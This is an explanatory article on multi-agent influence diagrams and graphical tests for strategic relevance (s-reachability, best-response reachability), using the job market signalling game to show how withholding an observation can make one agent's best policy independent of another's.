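# Cutting information channels so that one agent's best policy does not depend on another's

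## What does it mean for one agent's best policy to depend on another's?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each agent may depend on the choices of all. An agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it chooses whatever it expects to give it the highest payoff. In most games, an agent can't work out its best choice alone because that choice depends on how the others behave. How much it depends on them is partly a matter of what information the agent has. For example, a card player who sees an opponent bet has to consider what kind of hand the opponent bets on, but wouldn't need to if the bet were hidden.

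The designers of a game (such as an auction, a hiring procedure, or an interface between two pieces of software) often control who sees what. By withholding an observation, they can sometimes make one agent's best policy independent of another's. In other games, withholding an observation changes nothing or creates a dependence where there was none. A graph of the game called a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, shows which of these to expect. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version with the same title, 2003) introduced MAIDs by extending an older diagram of one agent's decision problem to several agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) later required the graph's arrows to stand for causes and called the result a causal game.

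### The job market game

A small game illustrates this dependence. A worker, who knows whether they are hard-working or lazy, chooses whether to go to university. A firm then sees the worker's education, but not their temperament, and chooses whether to hire them.

Hammond and colleagues give the game these payoffs. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, since lazy workers suffer more from three years of study. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one. It loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working worker, as an opportunity cost, and nothing by rejecting a lazy one. The table lists the worker's payoff first and the firm's second.

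| Worker | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

University teaches nothing of value here, so for a given temperament, the firm's payoff is the same with or without a degree. Education matters to the firm only as evidence of temperament.

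The story goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains how an employer can learn something from a credential that any applicant is free to acquire. The credential must cost less productive people more. Otherwise everyone faces the same wages and costs and buys the same amount of education, so the employer cannot tell them apart. After each round of hiring, the employer finds out how productive its hires are and revises its beliefs. The market is in equilibrium when the employer sets wages based on its beliefs, applicants choose their education in response, and the resulting data agree with those beliefs. So what the employer should believe depends on what applicants do, and what applicants should do depends on what the employer believes. The simpler version, in which the employer only hires or rejects, keeps this mutual dependence.

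### Drawing the game

The MAID for this game has five variables. Temperament is a *chance variable*, whose value nature draws with fixed probabilities. University and Hire are *decision variables*, the first for the worker and the second for the firm. The other two are *utility variables*, one for the worker's payoff and one for the firm's. By convention, chance variables are drawn as circles, decision variables as squares and utility variables as diamonds.

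Each variable has an arrow from every variable it directly depends on. The worker's payoff has arrows from Temperament, University and Hire. The firm's payoff has arrows only from Temperament and Hire, because the firm gains nothing from the degree itself. The other two arrows are *information edges*, which run into a decision variable and mean that the agent observes the arrow's source before choosing. One runs from Temperament to University, because the worker knows their own temperament, and the other runs from University to Hire, because the firm sees the worker's education.

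Missing arrows also help define the game. There is no arrow from Temperament to Hire, so the firm must choose without knowing the applicant's temperament. Adding that arrow would change the game by giving the firm this information.

The graph leaves out the probabilities of the chance variables and the sizes of the payoffs. These numbers make up the game's *parameterisation*, and many games with different parameterisations share the same graph.

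The agents' behavior is also still unspecified. A *decision rule* gives the probability of each action at one decision, for each thing the agent may observe there. The worker's rule consists of the probability *a* of going to university if hard-working and the probability *b* of going if lazy. The firm's rule consists of the probability *x* of hiring a graduate and the probability *y* of hiring someone without a degree. An agent's *policy* is the set of all its decision rules. Each agent in this game decides once, so its policy is a single decision rule, whereas an agent with three decisions would have a policy of three rules.

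Once every agent has a policy, every combination of events has a probability, and one finds it by multiplying along the graph:

Pr(temperament, education, hiring) = Pr(temperament) × Pr(education | temperament) × Pr(hiring | education)

The first factor is set by nature, the second by the worker's policy and the third by the firm's policy. Each agent's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs, weighted by these probabilities. An agent's policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give that agent a higher expected payoff while the other agents' policies stay fixed. The policies form a *Nash equilibrium* when every agent's policy is a best response to the others.

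### What the firm needs to know

Suppose the firm looks at an applicant's education and concludes that the applicant is a hard worker with probability *q*. The firm's expected payoff is 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 2 from hiring and −*q* from rejecting. Hiring is better when 5*q* − 2 > −*q*, that is, when *q* is above 1/3.

That threshold comes from the firm's own payoffs, and the firm can work it out without a thought for the worker. It cannot do the same for *q*. If a share *p* of workers is hard-working, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a graduate is hard-working as

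*q* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

and *a* and *b* are the worker's policy. With *p* = 1/2, the firm should hire graduates if *b* < 2*a*, so unless the lazy are at least twice as likely as the hard-working to go to university. It should hire people without a degree if 1 − *b* < 2(1 − *a*).

Under a policy where the hard-working go to university and the lazy don't, the firm should hire only graduates, which earns it 3/2 on average. If the policy is reversed, so that only the lazy go, the firm should hire only people without a degree, and it again earns 3/2. If it kept its old rule, it would hire all the lazy and reject all the hard-working, for an average of −3/2. In both cases the firm sees only whether someone has a degree, but how it should respond depends on which policy is in use.

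The firm's best policy depends on the worker's even if we set aside the reversed policy, which might seem absurd because the people who find university easier stay at home. If only the hard-working go to university, an applicant without a degree is certainly lazy and the firm should reject them. If nobody goes, half of the applicants without a degree are hard-working, which is more than 1/3, so the firm should accept them. Each of these two policies is sensible for the worker against some firm.

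We can calculate the worker's best policy against a given firm in the same way. A degree raises the chance of a job by *x* − *y*, which is worth 5(*x* − *y*) to the worker. The hard-working should therefore get a degree if *x* − *y* is above 1/5, and the lazy should if it is above 2/5. Between those two values, only the hard-working should get one. This means everyone should get a degree if the firm hires only graduates, and nobody should if it hires everyone.

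Neither agent can settle its policy first, then, and the Nash equilibria have to satisfy both conditions at once. With *p* = 1/2, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds:

- The worker never goes to university. The firm hires applicants without a degree, and may plan to treat graduates however it likes, since it never meets one. The worker expects 5.
- The lazy never go and the hard-working go half the time. The firm hires every graduate, and hires other applicants with probability 4/5. The worker expects 4.
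- The worker always goes. The firm hires every graduate, and would hire someone without a degree with probability at most 3/5. The worker expects 3.5.

The firm expects 1/2 in all of them. A degree doesn't perfectly identify hard workers in any of them, because a firm that relied on it would hire only graduates, and lazy workers would then get degrees, giving up 2 to gain 5.

### Strategic relevance

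Koller and Milch define this kind of dependence. One decision is *strategically relevant* to another if changing the rule at the first, with every other rule in the game held fixed, can make an optimal rule at the second no longer optimal. In their abstract, they describe this as an agent needing to "consider" the first rule in order to optimise the second. The worker's rule and the firm's rule are relevant to each other in this sense.

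Relevance need not be mutual. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, Alice considers poisoning a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden because it blocks the sea view from a patio she may build. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is sick and can call a tree doctor. Alice then learns whether the doctor came and decides whether to build the patio. Bob's rule for calling the doctor is relevant to Alice because she needs to know it to judge whether poisoning the tree is worth the trouble. Her poisoning rule is not relevant to Bob, because poison can kill the tree only by making it sick, and once he has seen how sick it is, knowing her rule would not help him.

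The *relevance graph* has one node for each decision rule and an arrow from rule A to rule B when A is relevant to B. (Koller and Milch (2001) draw the arrow the other way, from a rule to the one it relies on.) The relevance graph for the job market game has two nodes with an arrow in each direction, which form a cycle.

A *mechanised graph* adds the same information to the drawing of the game. Each variable receives an extra parent. For a decision variable, this parent stands for the decision rule; for a chance or utility variable, it stands for the probabilities or payoffs. Arrows into a decision-rule node show what an agent must know to choose that rule well. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, draw this graph for the job market game. The firm's rule has arrows from the worker's rule, the probabilities of temperament and the firm's own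 payoffs. The worker's rule has arrows from the firm's rule, the probabilities of temperament and the worker's own payoffs. (The arrow from the probabilities of temperament to the worker's rule exists only because the rule may prescribe anything for a temperament that never occurs.) No arrow runs from one agent's payoffs to the other agent's rule, because an agent who already knows the other's rule doesn't need to know the payoffs behind it.

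Because the graph has no numbers, one decision rule counts as relevant to another if changing the first can change the optimal choice for the second under *some* parameterisation of the graph. A particular game may lack that dependence. If a lazy employee in the job market game brought the firm a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 2, hiring would bring 1 + 2*q* and rejecting −*q*, so the firm should hire everybody whatever the worker's policy is. If the cost of university were instead raised to 6 for everyone, which is more than a job is worth, the worker should stay away whatever the firm does. Both changes leave the graph and its relevance graph the same, but each removes one of the dependences from the actual game.

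If a relevance graph has no arrow from A to B, then no choice of probabilities and payoffs will make B's best rule depend on A's, and a designer can rely on this even when unsure of every number in the game. An arrow means only that some numbers would produce the dependence. Koller and Milch's graphical test for relevance examines the paths of the graph. When it finds a dependence, their theorem guarantees that some game with the same graph has it, but not necessarily the game at hand. They acknowledge this weakness, which no test using the graph alone could avoid.

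### Why a designer might want the dependence gone

The original motive was computation. If the relevance graph has no cycles, the game can be solved one decision at a time. One first optimises a decision to which no other rule is relevant, then a decision that depends only on rules already fixed, and so on until none remain. In the story of the tree, Bob's rule for calling the doctor comes first, then Alice's rule for the patio, and the rule for the poison last. Each step is an ordinary one-agent decision problem. Koller and Milch prove that the result is a Nash equilibrium if no agent forgets what it knew or did.

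If the relevance graph has cycles, one only has to solve together the decisions that lie on the same cycle. Their test case was a road being built from north to south, with plots of land on both sides. Each owner sees what the neighbours to the north have built and chooses what to build. The relevance graph splits into pairs of facing plots, which one can solve pair by pair from the southern end. With four plots, the usual table of all combinations of policies would have about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Working pair by pair, their program solved a road with 34 plots in about 80 minutes.

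A designer may care more about predicting what agents will do than about computing time. The job market game has three kinds of equilibrium, and its rules don't determine which one occurs. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) counts eight equilibria in a military deterrence game with only two decisions. When decisions can be solved in sequence, each step has a definite answer, apart from ties. Mutual dependence also allows some equilibria that are bad for everyone, even though no one is acting foolishly. In Spence's numerical example, half the applicants have a productivity of 1 and half a productivity of 2, and without signalling all of them would earn 1.5. With signalling, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but have less than 1.5 left after paying for their education.

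An agent doesn't need to model or predict another agent to choose well if its own best policy is the same whatever the other agent's policy is. Mishra and colleagues suggest this kind of use for the mechanised graph, which is to read a designer's requirements off it, and they name the design of safe AI systems as an application.

An agent whose best policy does not depend on another's may still have a reason to influence the other, because its payoff can depend heavily on what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Neither needs to predict the other, but each has a strong reason to keep the other silent. Ending strategic relevance removes the reason to influence another agent so that its behaviour fits one's own plans, but not any reason that comes from caring how the other acts.

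The causal reading of the graph matters because any change that a designer makes to a game also changes what the agents will want to do. Hammond and colleagues consider a lottery that sends each worker to university with probability 1/2, regardless of temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery before it chooses its policy, it can no longer treat a degree as evidence of temperament. Half of the applicants with degrees are hard-working, and so are half of those without, so the firm hires everyone and the worker's expected utility is 17/4. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it may go on hiring only graduates, as in the third equilibrium above. The worker's expected utility is then only 7/4, because the firm had no chance to adapt its policy to the lottery.

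Removing an information edge is a change of the same kind. If the firm stops looking at degrees but workers don't know this, the workers may keep paying for degrees. Mishra and colleagues count removing an edge among the changes whose effects can be computed in a causal game, for any division of the agents into those who know of the change and those who don't. They add that one must then redraw the edges between decision rules, because a change at one decision can alter which rules are relevant at another.

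## How does the graph show that a dependence exists?

We can tell from the graph's arrows alone that the firm needs to know the worker's policy, without the probabilities and payoffs used in the Bayes' rule calculation. To do this, we look for a certain kind of path from the worker's decision rule to the firm's payoff. This test uses *d-separation*, a method for determining from a graph whether learning about one variable could change what we should believe about another.

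### Open and closed paths

Suppose a car fails to start whenever its battery is flat or its tank is empty. Cold nights cause flat batteries and also frost on the windows. A driver whose car fails to start is late for work. The graph of this story has five arrows:

- Frost ← Cold night → Flat battery → Car fails ← Empty tank
- Car fails → Late for work

A path is a route between two variables that follows arrows in either direction and visits no variable twice. Whether it is open or closed depends on which variables one has observed and on which of three ways the arrows meet at each variable along the path.

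In a *chain*, all the arrows point the same way, as in Flat battery → Car fails → Late for work. A flat battery makes lateness more likely. Observing the middle variable closes the chain, so someone who already knows that the car failed to start learns nothing more about lateness from the battery.

In a *fork*, two arrows leave the middle variable, as in Frost ← Cold night → Flat battery. Frost is evidence of a flat battery, though neither causes the other. Once someone knows how cold the night was, frost is no longer evidence of a flat battery, so observing the middle variable closes a fork too.

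In a *collider*, two arrows enter the middle variable, as in Flat battery → Car fails ← Empty tank. Observing the middle variable now has the opposite effect. Suppose one battery in ten is flat and one tank in ten is empty, independently. Across all cars, the state of the tank gives no information about the battery. Among cars that fail to start, 53% have a flat battery. If such a car has a full tank, its battery must be flat. If the tank is empty, that already explains the failure, and the chance of a flat battery falls back to 10%. A collider is therefore closed until one observes it, and observing it links its causes. Observing one of its effects also links them, usually more weakly. For example, someone who knows only that the driver was late should think a flat battery less likely after learning that the tank was empty.

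A longer path is open only if it is open at every variable between its ends. The path from Frost to Empty tank runs through a fork at Cold night, a chain at Flat battery and a collider at Car fails. With nothing observed, the collider closes it. Observing that the car failed opens the path, because frost is then evidence of a flat battery, which makes an empty tank less likely. Also observing whether the night was cold closes the path again at the fork.

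A set of observed variables *d-separates* two variables if it leaves every path between them closed. The two variables are then independent given the observed ones, for any probabilities assigned to the graph. If any path is open, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent.

In the job market game, for example, observing University d-separates Temperament from Hire. It blocks the chain from Temperament through University to Hire, and every other path is already blocked at the worker's or the firm's payoff, an unobserved node where two arrows meet. This means that among applicants with the same education, those the firm hires are no more likely to be hard-working than those it rejects, since the firm sees nothing else about them.

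### The test for strategic relevance

Koller and Milch turned d-separation into a test for strategic relevance, which they call *s-reachability*. To find out whether agent A's decision rule is relevant to agent B's rule at some decision, one takes four steps:

1. Add a new variable to the graph with a single arrow, into A's decision. It stands for A's decision rule.
2. Count B's decision as observed, along with everything B observes when making it.
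3. Pick out B's own utility variables that lie downstream of B's decision, meaning that one can reach them from it by following arrows forwards.
4. Look for an open path from the new variable to any of these utility variables. If there is one, A's rule is relevant to B's rule. If there is none, it isn't.

Step 2 holds B's observation and action fixed because B chooses an action separately for each observation it might make, and compares actions by what would result from each. Step 3 leaves out payoffs that B cannot affect at this decision, since they can't favour one action over another.

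To test whether the worker's rule is relevant to the firm's, draw an arrow from a new variable, Worker's rule, into University. The firm's decision is Hire, and it observes University, so both count as observed. The only utility variable to consider is the firm's payoff. One path to it is:

Worker's rule → University ← Temperament → Firm's payoff

This path is open at University, a collider that the firm has observed, and at Temperament, a fork that it has not observed, so the worker's rule is relevant to the firm's. The path is the graphical counterpart of the calculation with Bayes' rule. The more obvious route, from University through Hire to the firm's payoff, is closed because University is the middle of a chain there and the firm has observed it.

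For the other direction, attach a new variable, Firm's rule, to Hire. The worker's decision is University and the worker observes Temperament, so these two now count as observed. The utility variable is the worker's payoff:

Firm's rule → Hire → Worker's payoff

Hire is the middle node of a chain, and the worker hasn't observed it when choosing, so the path is open. The firm's rule is therefore relevant to the worker's rule, so the relevance graph has a cycle.

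The table below applies the test to four games in which A and B each move once. The games follow examples that Koller and Milch used to show that whether the agents move at the same time does not determine which rules are relevant.

| Game | Open path from A's rule to B's payoff | Open path from B's rule to A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B sees A's move. Each payoff depends on both moves. | None | B's rule → B's move → A's payoff |
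| Neither sees the other's move. Each payoff depends on both moves. | A's rule → A's move → B's payoff | B's rule → B's move → A's payoff |
| Neither sees the other's move. B's payoff depends on both moves, A's only on A's. | A's rule → A's move → B's payoff | None |
| A sees a card and bets. B sees the bet but not the card, then bets. Each payoff depends on the card and both bets. | A's rule → A's bet ← Card → B's payoff | B's rule → B's bet → A's payoff |

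In the top row, B doesn't need A's rule because it sees A's move, and nothing else about A matters to it. In the card game, B also sees A's move, but the card is hidden, so B needs A's rule to judge what the bet reveals about it.

To find the remaining arrows of the mechanised graph, one applies the same four steps to each of the other variables, with the new parent standing for that variable's probabilities or payoffs. The probabilities of temperament are relevant to the firm because a parent of Temperament has an open path through Temperament to the firm's payoff. The worker's payoffs are not relevant to the firm, because a parent of the worker's payoff can reach the rest of the graph only through that payoff, which blocks the path because it is a collider that the firm doesn't observe and that has no effects.

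### Why the test works

The firm's expected payoff is a sum over every combination of education and hiring:

Expected payoff = Σ Pr(education) × Pr(hiring | education) × E(firm's payoff | education, hiring)

The last factor, written E, is the firm's average payoff when it sees that education level and makes that hiring decision. The firm controls only the middle factor, its own decision rule. For each education level that occurs, it should choose the hiring decision that makes the last factor largest. Its best choice at that level therefore depends on the worker's rule only if the worker's rule can change the last factor.

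In 1990, Geiger, Verma and Pearl showed how to tell, in graphs without decisions, whether changing one variable's probabilities can change a conditional probability elsewhere. Their method adds a parent to the variable and checks for an open path. Koller and Milch's test applies this method to the conditional probabilities on which an agent's best choice depends.

They prove that the test is *sound*: if it finds no open path, A's rule is not relevant to B's rule in any game with that graph. When every path is closed, B's expected payoff from each action, given what it observes, is the same whatever rule A follows. They also prove that the test is *complete*: if there is an open path, some probabilities and payoffs for the same graph make B's best rule depend on A's. The job market game is one example. With other numbers the dependence can disappear, as in the prisoner's dilemma, which has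 the graph in the second row of the table.

A designer can test the other rules one at a time, because Koller and Milch show that rules that are irrelevant to B's rule individually are also irrelevant in combination. If neither A's rule nor C's rule is relevant to B's and both change, we can treat the changes as happening one after the other. B's rule is still optimal after A's change because A's rule isn't relevant to it, and it is still optimal after C's change for the same reason.

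### Situations that never occur

The worker's rule can also change another factor in the formula for the firm's expected payoff, the probability of each education level. The size of this probability doesn't affect what the firm should do on seeing a degree. But if an education level has zero probability, the firm can plan to do anything there without lowering its expected payoff. If the worker's rule then changes so that the level occurs, the same plan can lower that payoff.

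Hammond and colleagues give a second test that takes this into account, *best-response reachability*. It keeps the new parent for A's rule. A's rule counts as relevant to B's if either of two conditions holds:

- **Payoff condition:** there is an open path from the new parent to B's downstream utility variables, with B's decision and observations counted as observed. This is s-reachability.
- **Observation condition:** there is an open path from the new parent to something B observes at its decision, with nothing counted as observed.

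The test assumes that B has at least one utility variable downstream of the decision. Otherwise B is indifferent between all its rules, so no rule at another decision can affect which of them is best.

The observation condition holds exactly when B observes A's action or something that A's action can affect, which is easy to see on the graph. Because the condition doesn't involve conditioning on any variable, every collider is closed, and an open path from the new parent can only follow the arrows forwards through A's decision.

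The two tests disagree in a version of the job market game where workers don't know their own temperament when they choose whether to go to university. This change removes the arrow from Temperament to University. The path that made the firm depend on the worker ran along this arrow, and no other path to the firm's payoff is open. The path from University through the worker's payoff to Temperament is closed, both because the firm has observed University and because the worker's payoff is an unobserved collider. By s-reachability, the worker's rule is therefore no longer relevant to the firm's.

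The calculation gives the same result. As with the lottery, workers of both temperaments now go to university with the same probability, so a degree carries no information about temperament. If half of all workers are hard-working, the firm should hire everyone, and it can choose this rule without knowing the worker's policy.

The worker's policy is still relevant to the firm's under best-response reachability, because the firm observes University. If every worker goes to university, hiring only graduates earns the firm 1/2 on average, the same as hiring everyone, because every applicant has a degree. If no worker goes, hiring only graduates means rejecting everyone, which earns the firm −1/2, while hiring everyone still earns 1/2. The firm's set of best responses therefore changes with the worker's policy, even though hiring everyone is always in the set.

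Hammond and colleagues prove completeness for the observation condition with a construction of the same kind. Every variable on the path from A's rule to B's observation copies the one before it, so A's rule controls whether B sees a 0 or a 1. B's payoff is the number B plays, either 0 or 1. If A's rule ensures that B always sees a 1, B can plan to play 0 on seeing a 0 without lowering its payoff, but if A's rule changes so that B sometimes sees a 0, that plan lowers B's expected payoff.

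This example also shows a gap in the definition of strategic relevance that Koller and Milch gave in 2001. By that definition, one rule is relevant to another if changing it can make an optimal rule no longer optimal. Hiring only graduates is optimal when everyone goes to university but not when nobody does, so the worker's rule is relevant if the definition is taken literally, but not according to the s-reachability test. Hammond and colleagues use a version with an extra clause for poor choices in situations of zero probability. A loss counts as a sign of relevance only if the agent could not have avoided it by planning better for situations that did not arise before the change. The firm could have avoided its loss by planning to hire applicants without a degree, so the worker's rule is not relevant under this version, which matches the result of the test.

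The two tests also disagree about Bob's tree. Alice's rule for poisoning it is irrelevant to Bob under s-reachability but relevant under best-response reachability, because poison affects the sickness he sees. If poison were the only cause of sickness and Alice never used it, Bob would never see a sick tree, so any plan for one would be a best response.

### Which equilibrium the designer expects

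Best-response reachability suits Nash equilibrium, which does not restrict what agents plan for situations that never occur. If each agent makes a single decision, a combination of rules is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every rule is a best response.

In the game where workers don't know their own temperament, this freedom can hurt the worker. Suppose the firm hires only graduates and every worker goes to university. University lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5 on average but leads to a job worth 5, so going is a best response. The firm's rule is also a best response, because the firm never has to reject anyone. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the worker's expected payoff is 3.5. Yet the firm would lose by rejecting an applicant without a degree, because that applicant would be as likely to be hard-working as anyone else. Game theorists call such a plan a *non-credible threat*.

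*Subgame perfect equilibrium* excludes these threats. A subgame is a part of the game that one can solve without knowing the rules in the rest of it, and policies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that can arise. Hammond and colleagues use s-reachability to find the subgames of a MAID. Here, the firm's decision, temperament and the firm's payoff form one subgame for each education level. The firm should hire in both. Since the worker will get a job either way, they don't go to university and expect a payoff of 5.

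Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give an example in which the agent with the threat moves last. Two driverless taxis from different companies each stop at one of two neighbouring hotels, one expensive and one cheap, and the second taxi sees where the first has stopped. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for customers. By s-reachability, the second taxi's rule is relevant to the first taxi's but not the other way round, so the relevance graph has no cycle.

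The taxi game has three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomises, and only one of them is subgame perfect. In one of the others, the second taxi's rule is to stop at the expensive hotel whatever the first taxi does, so the first taxi goes to the cheap one. If the first taxi went to the expensive hotel, the second would get 2 by joining it and 3 by going to the cheap hotel, so the second taxi's rule contains a non-credible threat. The rule is a best response only if the first taxi avoids the expensive hotel. Best-response reachability includes this dependence, but s-reachability omits it.

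Subgames are easier to find in a MAID than in a *game tree*, the usual drawing of a game, where each branch is a possible sequence of events. Hammond and colleagues consider a version of the job market game in which the firm's profit depends on the worker's education but not their temperament, which only the worker knows. In the game tree, no smaller part of the game counts as a subgame, because the firm doesn't know the worker's temperament and so can't tell which branch it is on. In the MAID, removing the arrow from Temperament to the firm's payoff removes the only open path from the worker's rule to that payoff, so the hiring decision is a subgame of its own. This is why subgame perfection can exclude more non-credible threats in a MAID than in the corresponding tree.

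Using s-reachability in this way requires an agent with several decisions to have *sufficient recall*, meaning that the relevance graph of its own decision rules has no cycle. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always has sufficient recall. Without it, a game may have no subgame perfect equilibrium.

A designer who wants an agent to be able to choose well without predicting another agent can use s-reachability. If no rule is relevant by this test, the agent can take the best action for each observation, and this policy is optimal whatever the others do. But the test doesn't guarantee that the agent will adopt that policy. An agent that has learned from experience may respond badly to situations it has never seen, as a firm that had only met graduates might respond badly to a non-graduate. A designer who must allow for this needs the stricter test, under which hiding an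 action from an agent is not enough if the agent still sees something the action affects.

The difference between the tests disappears if the agents make occasional mistakes. When every action has at least a small probability, so does every observation that the actions could produce, and an agent does worse if it plans badly for any of them. If a few workers skipped university by accident, a firm that rejected them would do worse. *Trembling hand perfect equilibrium* uses this idea to keep only those equilibria that are limits of equilibria in games where each agent must play every action with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero.

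### Running the test

The test uses no numbers, so it takes little computation compared with solving the game afterwards. Koller and Milch point to an existing procedure called Bayes-Ball, which traces all open paths from a set of variables at once. For one decision, it finds every relevant rule in time proportional to the size of the graph. Repeating this for every decision gives the whole relevance graph in time that grows with the square of the number of variables.

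The Oxford and DeepMind researchers who work on causal games have released PyCID, a Python library for working with these graphs. According to the 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues, the code solves a game by working backwards through its subgames. Where several decisions depend on each other, it converts that part into a game tree and passes it to Gambit, a standard program for solving games.

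The test also applies to one agent that decides several times, since its later rule may depend on its earlier one. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) uses s-reachability to split economic models into stages. Its simplest example is a consumer who lives for two periods and decides how much to spend in each. Spending in the first period affects the second only through savings, which the consumer knows when deciding again. This closes every path from the first spending rule to the later payoff, so one can solve the second period without knowing how the consumer behaved in the first.

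The example then adds habits. A consumer who spent a lot in the first period is harder to satisfy in the second, so the graph now has a path from first-period spending to the later payoff that does not run through savings. Knowing how much money is left doesn't close this path, but also observing the habit when choosing again does. One can then solve the second period separately for each combination of wealth and habit.

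Benthall and Lujan prove a general version of this. Call the variables that connect an earlier stage to a later one the bridge. If the later decisions and everything observed when they are made d-separate the bridge from the later payoffs, no later decision rule depends on an earlier one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some models that fail it can still be split. When it holds, splitting the model can greatly shorten the search. With 1,000 possible policies in each stage and 10 possible values of the bridge, a naive search compares 1,000,000 combinations, while solving the later stage for each value of the bridge and then the earlier stage takes about 11,000 comparisons. Benthall and Lujan treat only a single agent and leave models with several agents to later work.

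## Which dependences can be removed by cutting information?

One agent's rule is relevant to another's as long as any open path connects them, so a designer who wants to end the dependence has to close every such path. Withholding an observation closes some paths but has no effect on others, depending mainly on whether the path contains a collider. The presence or absence of a collider also explains why the agent needs to know the other's rule.

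### Two kinds of open path

Suppose s-reachability finds an open path from A's rule to B's payoff. The first arrow points forwards, from the variable that represents A's rule to A's action. Either all the later arrows also point forwards, or the direction changes at some variable. The first such variable is a collider, because both of its arrows on the path point into it.

A path without a collider can therefore have only one shape:

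A's rule → A's action → … → B's payoff

The path is open only if B observes neither A's action nor anything else along it. A's action then affects B's payoff in a way B can't see when choosing, so B has to know A's rule to predict the effect. This is called *dependence through consequences*. The worker in the job market game depends on the firm in this way, because workers choose whether to go to university before they learn whether the firm will hire them.

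If the path has a collider, the first one is either A's action or something that A's action affects, since every arrow before it points forwards. The path is open there only if B observes the collider or one of its effects. Beyond the collider, the path runs backwards to some other cause of what B sees, and eventually reaches B's payoff. The shortest version is:

A's rule → A's action ← Hidden fact → B's payoff

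A knows the hidden fact when acting, so A's action can be evidence about it. B needs to know A's rule to interpret that evidence. This is *dependence through inference*. The firm depends on the worker in this way, because it can't infer from a degree whether the worker is hard-working or lazy without knowing which type goes to university.

Every path either has a collider or doesn't, so every case of strategic relevance involves at least one of these two kinds of dependence.

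### Ending a dependence through inference

A path with a collider is open only because B observes something, so withholding that observation closes it. An agent that observes nothing can't depend on another agent through inference.

In the job market game, a designer can cut either of two information edges. Removing the edge from University to Hire hides the degree from the firm, which leaves University as a collider that nobody observes. Removing the edge from Temperament to University keeps workers from knowing their own temperament, so a degree can't be evidence of it.

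Hiding the worker's degree from the firm removes more dependence than hiding the worker's temperament from the worker. If the worker doesn't know their temperament, their rule still determines whether the firm ever meets a graduate, so that rule remains relevant under best-response reachability. If the firm can't see degrees, it observes nothing that the worker can affect, and the worker's rule is irrelevant under both tests. Mishra and colleagues describe this loss of relevance as a side effect of hiding information. A designer who hid degrees for another reason, such as privacy, would also make the firm's best policy independent of the worker's.

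The designer also has to hide the effects of the degree. If the firm sees a three-year gap in an applicant's employment record from their time at university, the path stays open, because the gap is an effect of the degree, which is the collider.

Keeping the sender ignorant doesn't help if the collider lies further along the path than the sender's action. Suppose workers don't know their own temperament, and the firm looks at a test result instead of a degree. Hard-working applicants always pass. Lazy applicants pass only if they had coaching, and each worker chooses whether to get it. The open path is:

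Worker's rule → Coaching → Test result ← Temperament → Firm's payoff

Suppose a quarter of workers are hard-working and the firm's payoffs are the same as before, so it should hire anyone whose chance of being hard-working is above 1/3. If nobody gets coaching, only hard-working workers pass, so the firm should hire everyone who passes. If everyone gets coaching, everyone passes, and the firm should reject them all because only a quarter are hard-working. The firm's best choice changes when two-thirds of workers get coaching. The worker has no information that the designer could take away, so the only information edge the designer can cut is the one from the test result to the firm.

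If coaching also made workers better at the job, a second path would run directly from Coaching to the firm's payoff. The firm's best policy would then also depend on the worker's through consequences, and hiding the test result would not remove that dependence.

### The job market without visible degrees

If the firm in the original game stops seeing degrees and everyone knows it, the firm has to treat all applicants alike. Half of the workers are hard-working, so hiring everyone earns the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting everyone earns it −0.5. The firm therefore hires everyone, whatever the worker's policy is.

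If the firm doesn't see a worker's degree, the degree can't improve the worker's chance of a job, and it still lowers the worker's payoff by 1 or 2. So no one goes to university, and every worker gets a payoff of 5. This is the only Nash equilibrium, because each agent's choice is strictly better than the alternative whatever the other agent does.

Hammond and colleagues found three kinds of equilibrium in the uncut game. The table compares them with the equilibrium of the cut game.

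| Equilibrium | Hard-working worker's payoff | Lazy worker's payoff | Firm's payoff | Workers who get a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can't see degrees | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Firm sees degrees, nobody goes | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Firm sees degrees, half of the hard-working go | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 85% |
| Firm sees degrees, everybody goes | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 100% |

The third row is a *mixed* equilibrium, meaning that some agents randomise. A hard-working worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and, because the firm hires 4/5 of other applicants, 4/5 × 5 = 4 without one, and so is willing to randomise. A lazy worker would get only 3 with a degree and stays away. Among applicants without a degree, 1/3 are hard-working, which is exactly the firm's threshold, so the firm is willing to randomise too. (Mishra and colleagues give the chance of a job in this equilibrium as 9/10. That is right for hard-working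 workers, but lazy ones have a chance of only 4/5.)

The second and fourth rows are *pooling* equilibria, in which workers of both temperaments do the same thing. If nobody goes, the result is the same as in the cut game. Hiding degrees therefore guarantees the best outcome for workers, which is otherwise only one of several possible.

The firm loses nothing because in each of these equilibria it would do just as well by hiring everyone without looking at degrees. With other payoffs, seeing degrees can help the firm. If university lowered a lazy worker's payoff by 6 instead of 2, there would be an equilibrium in which only hard-working people go and the firm hires only graduates, earning 1.5. Hiding degrees would reduce the firm's payoff to 0.5 but raise the average worker's from 2 to 5.

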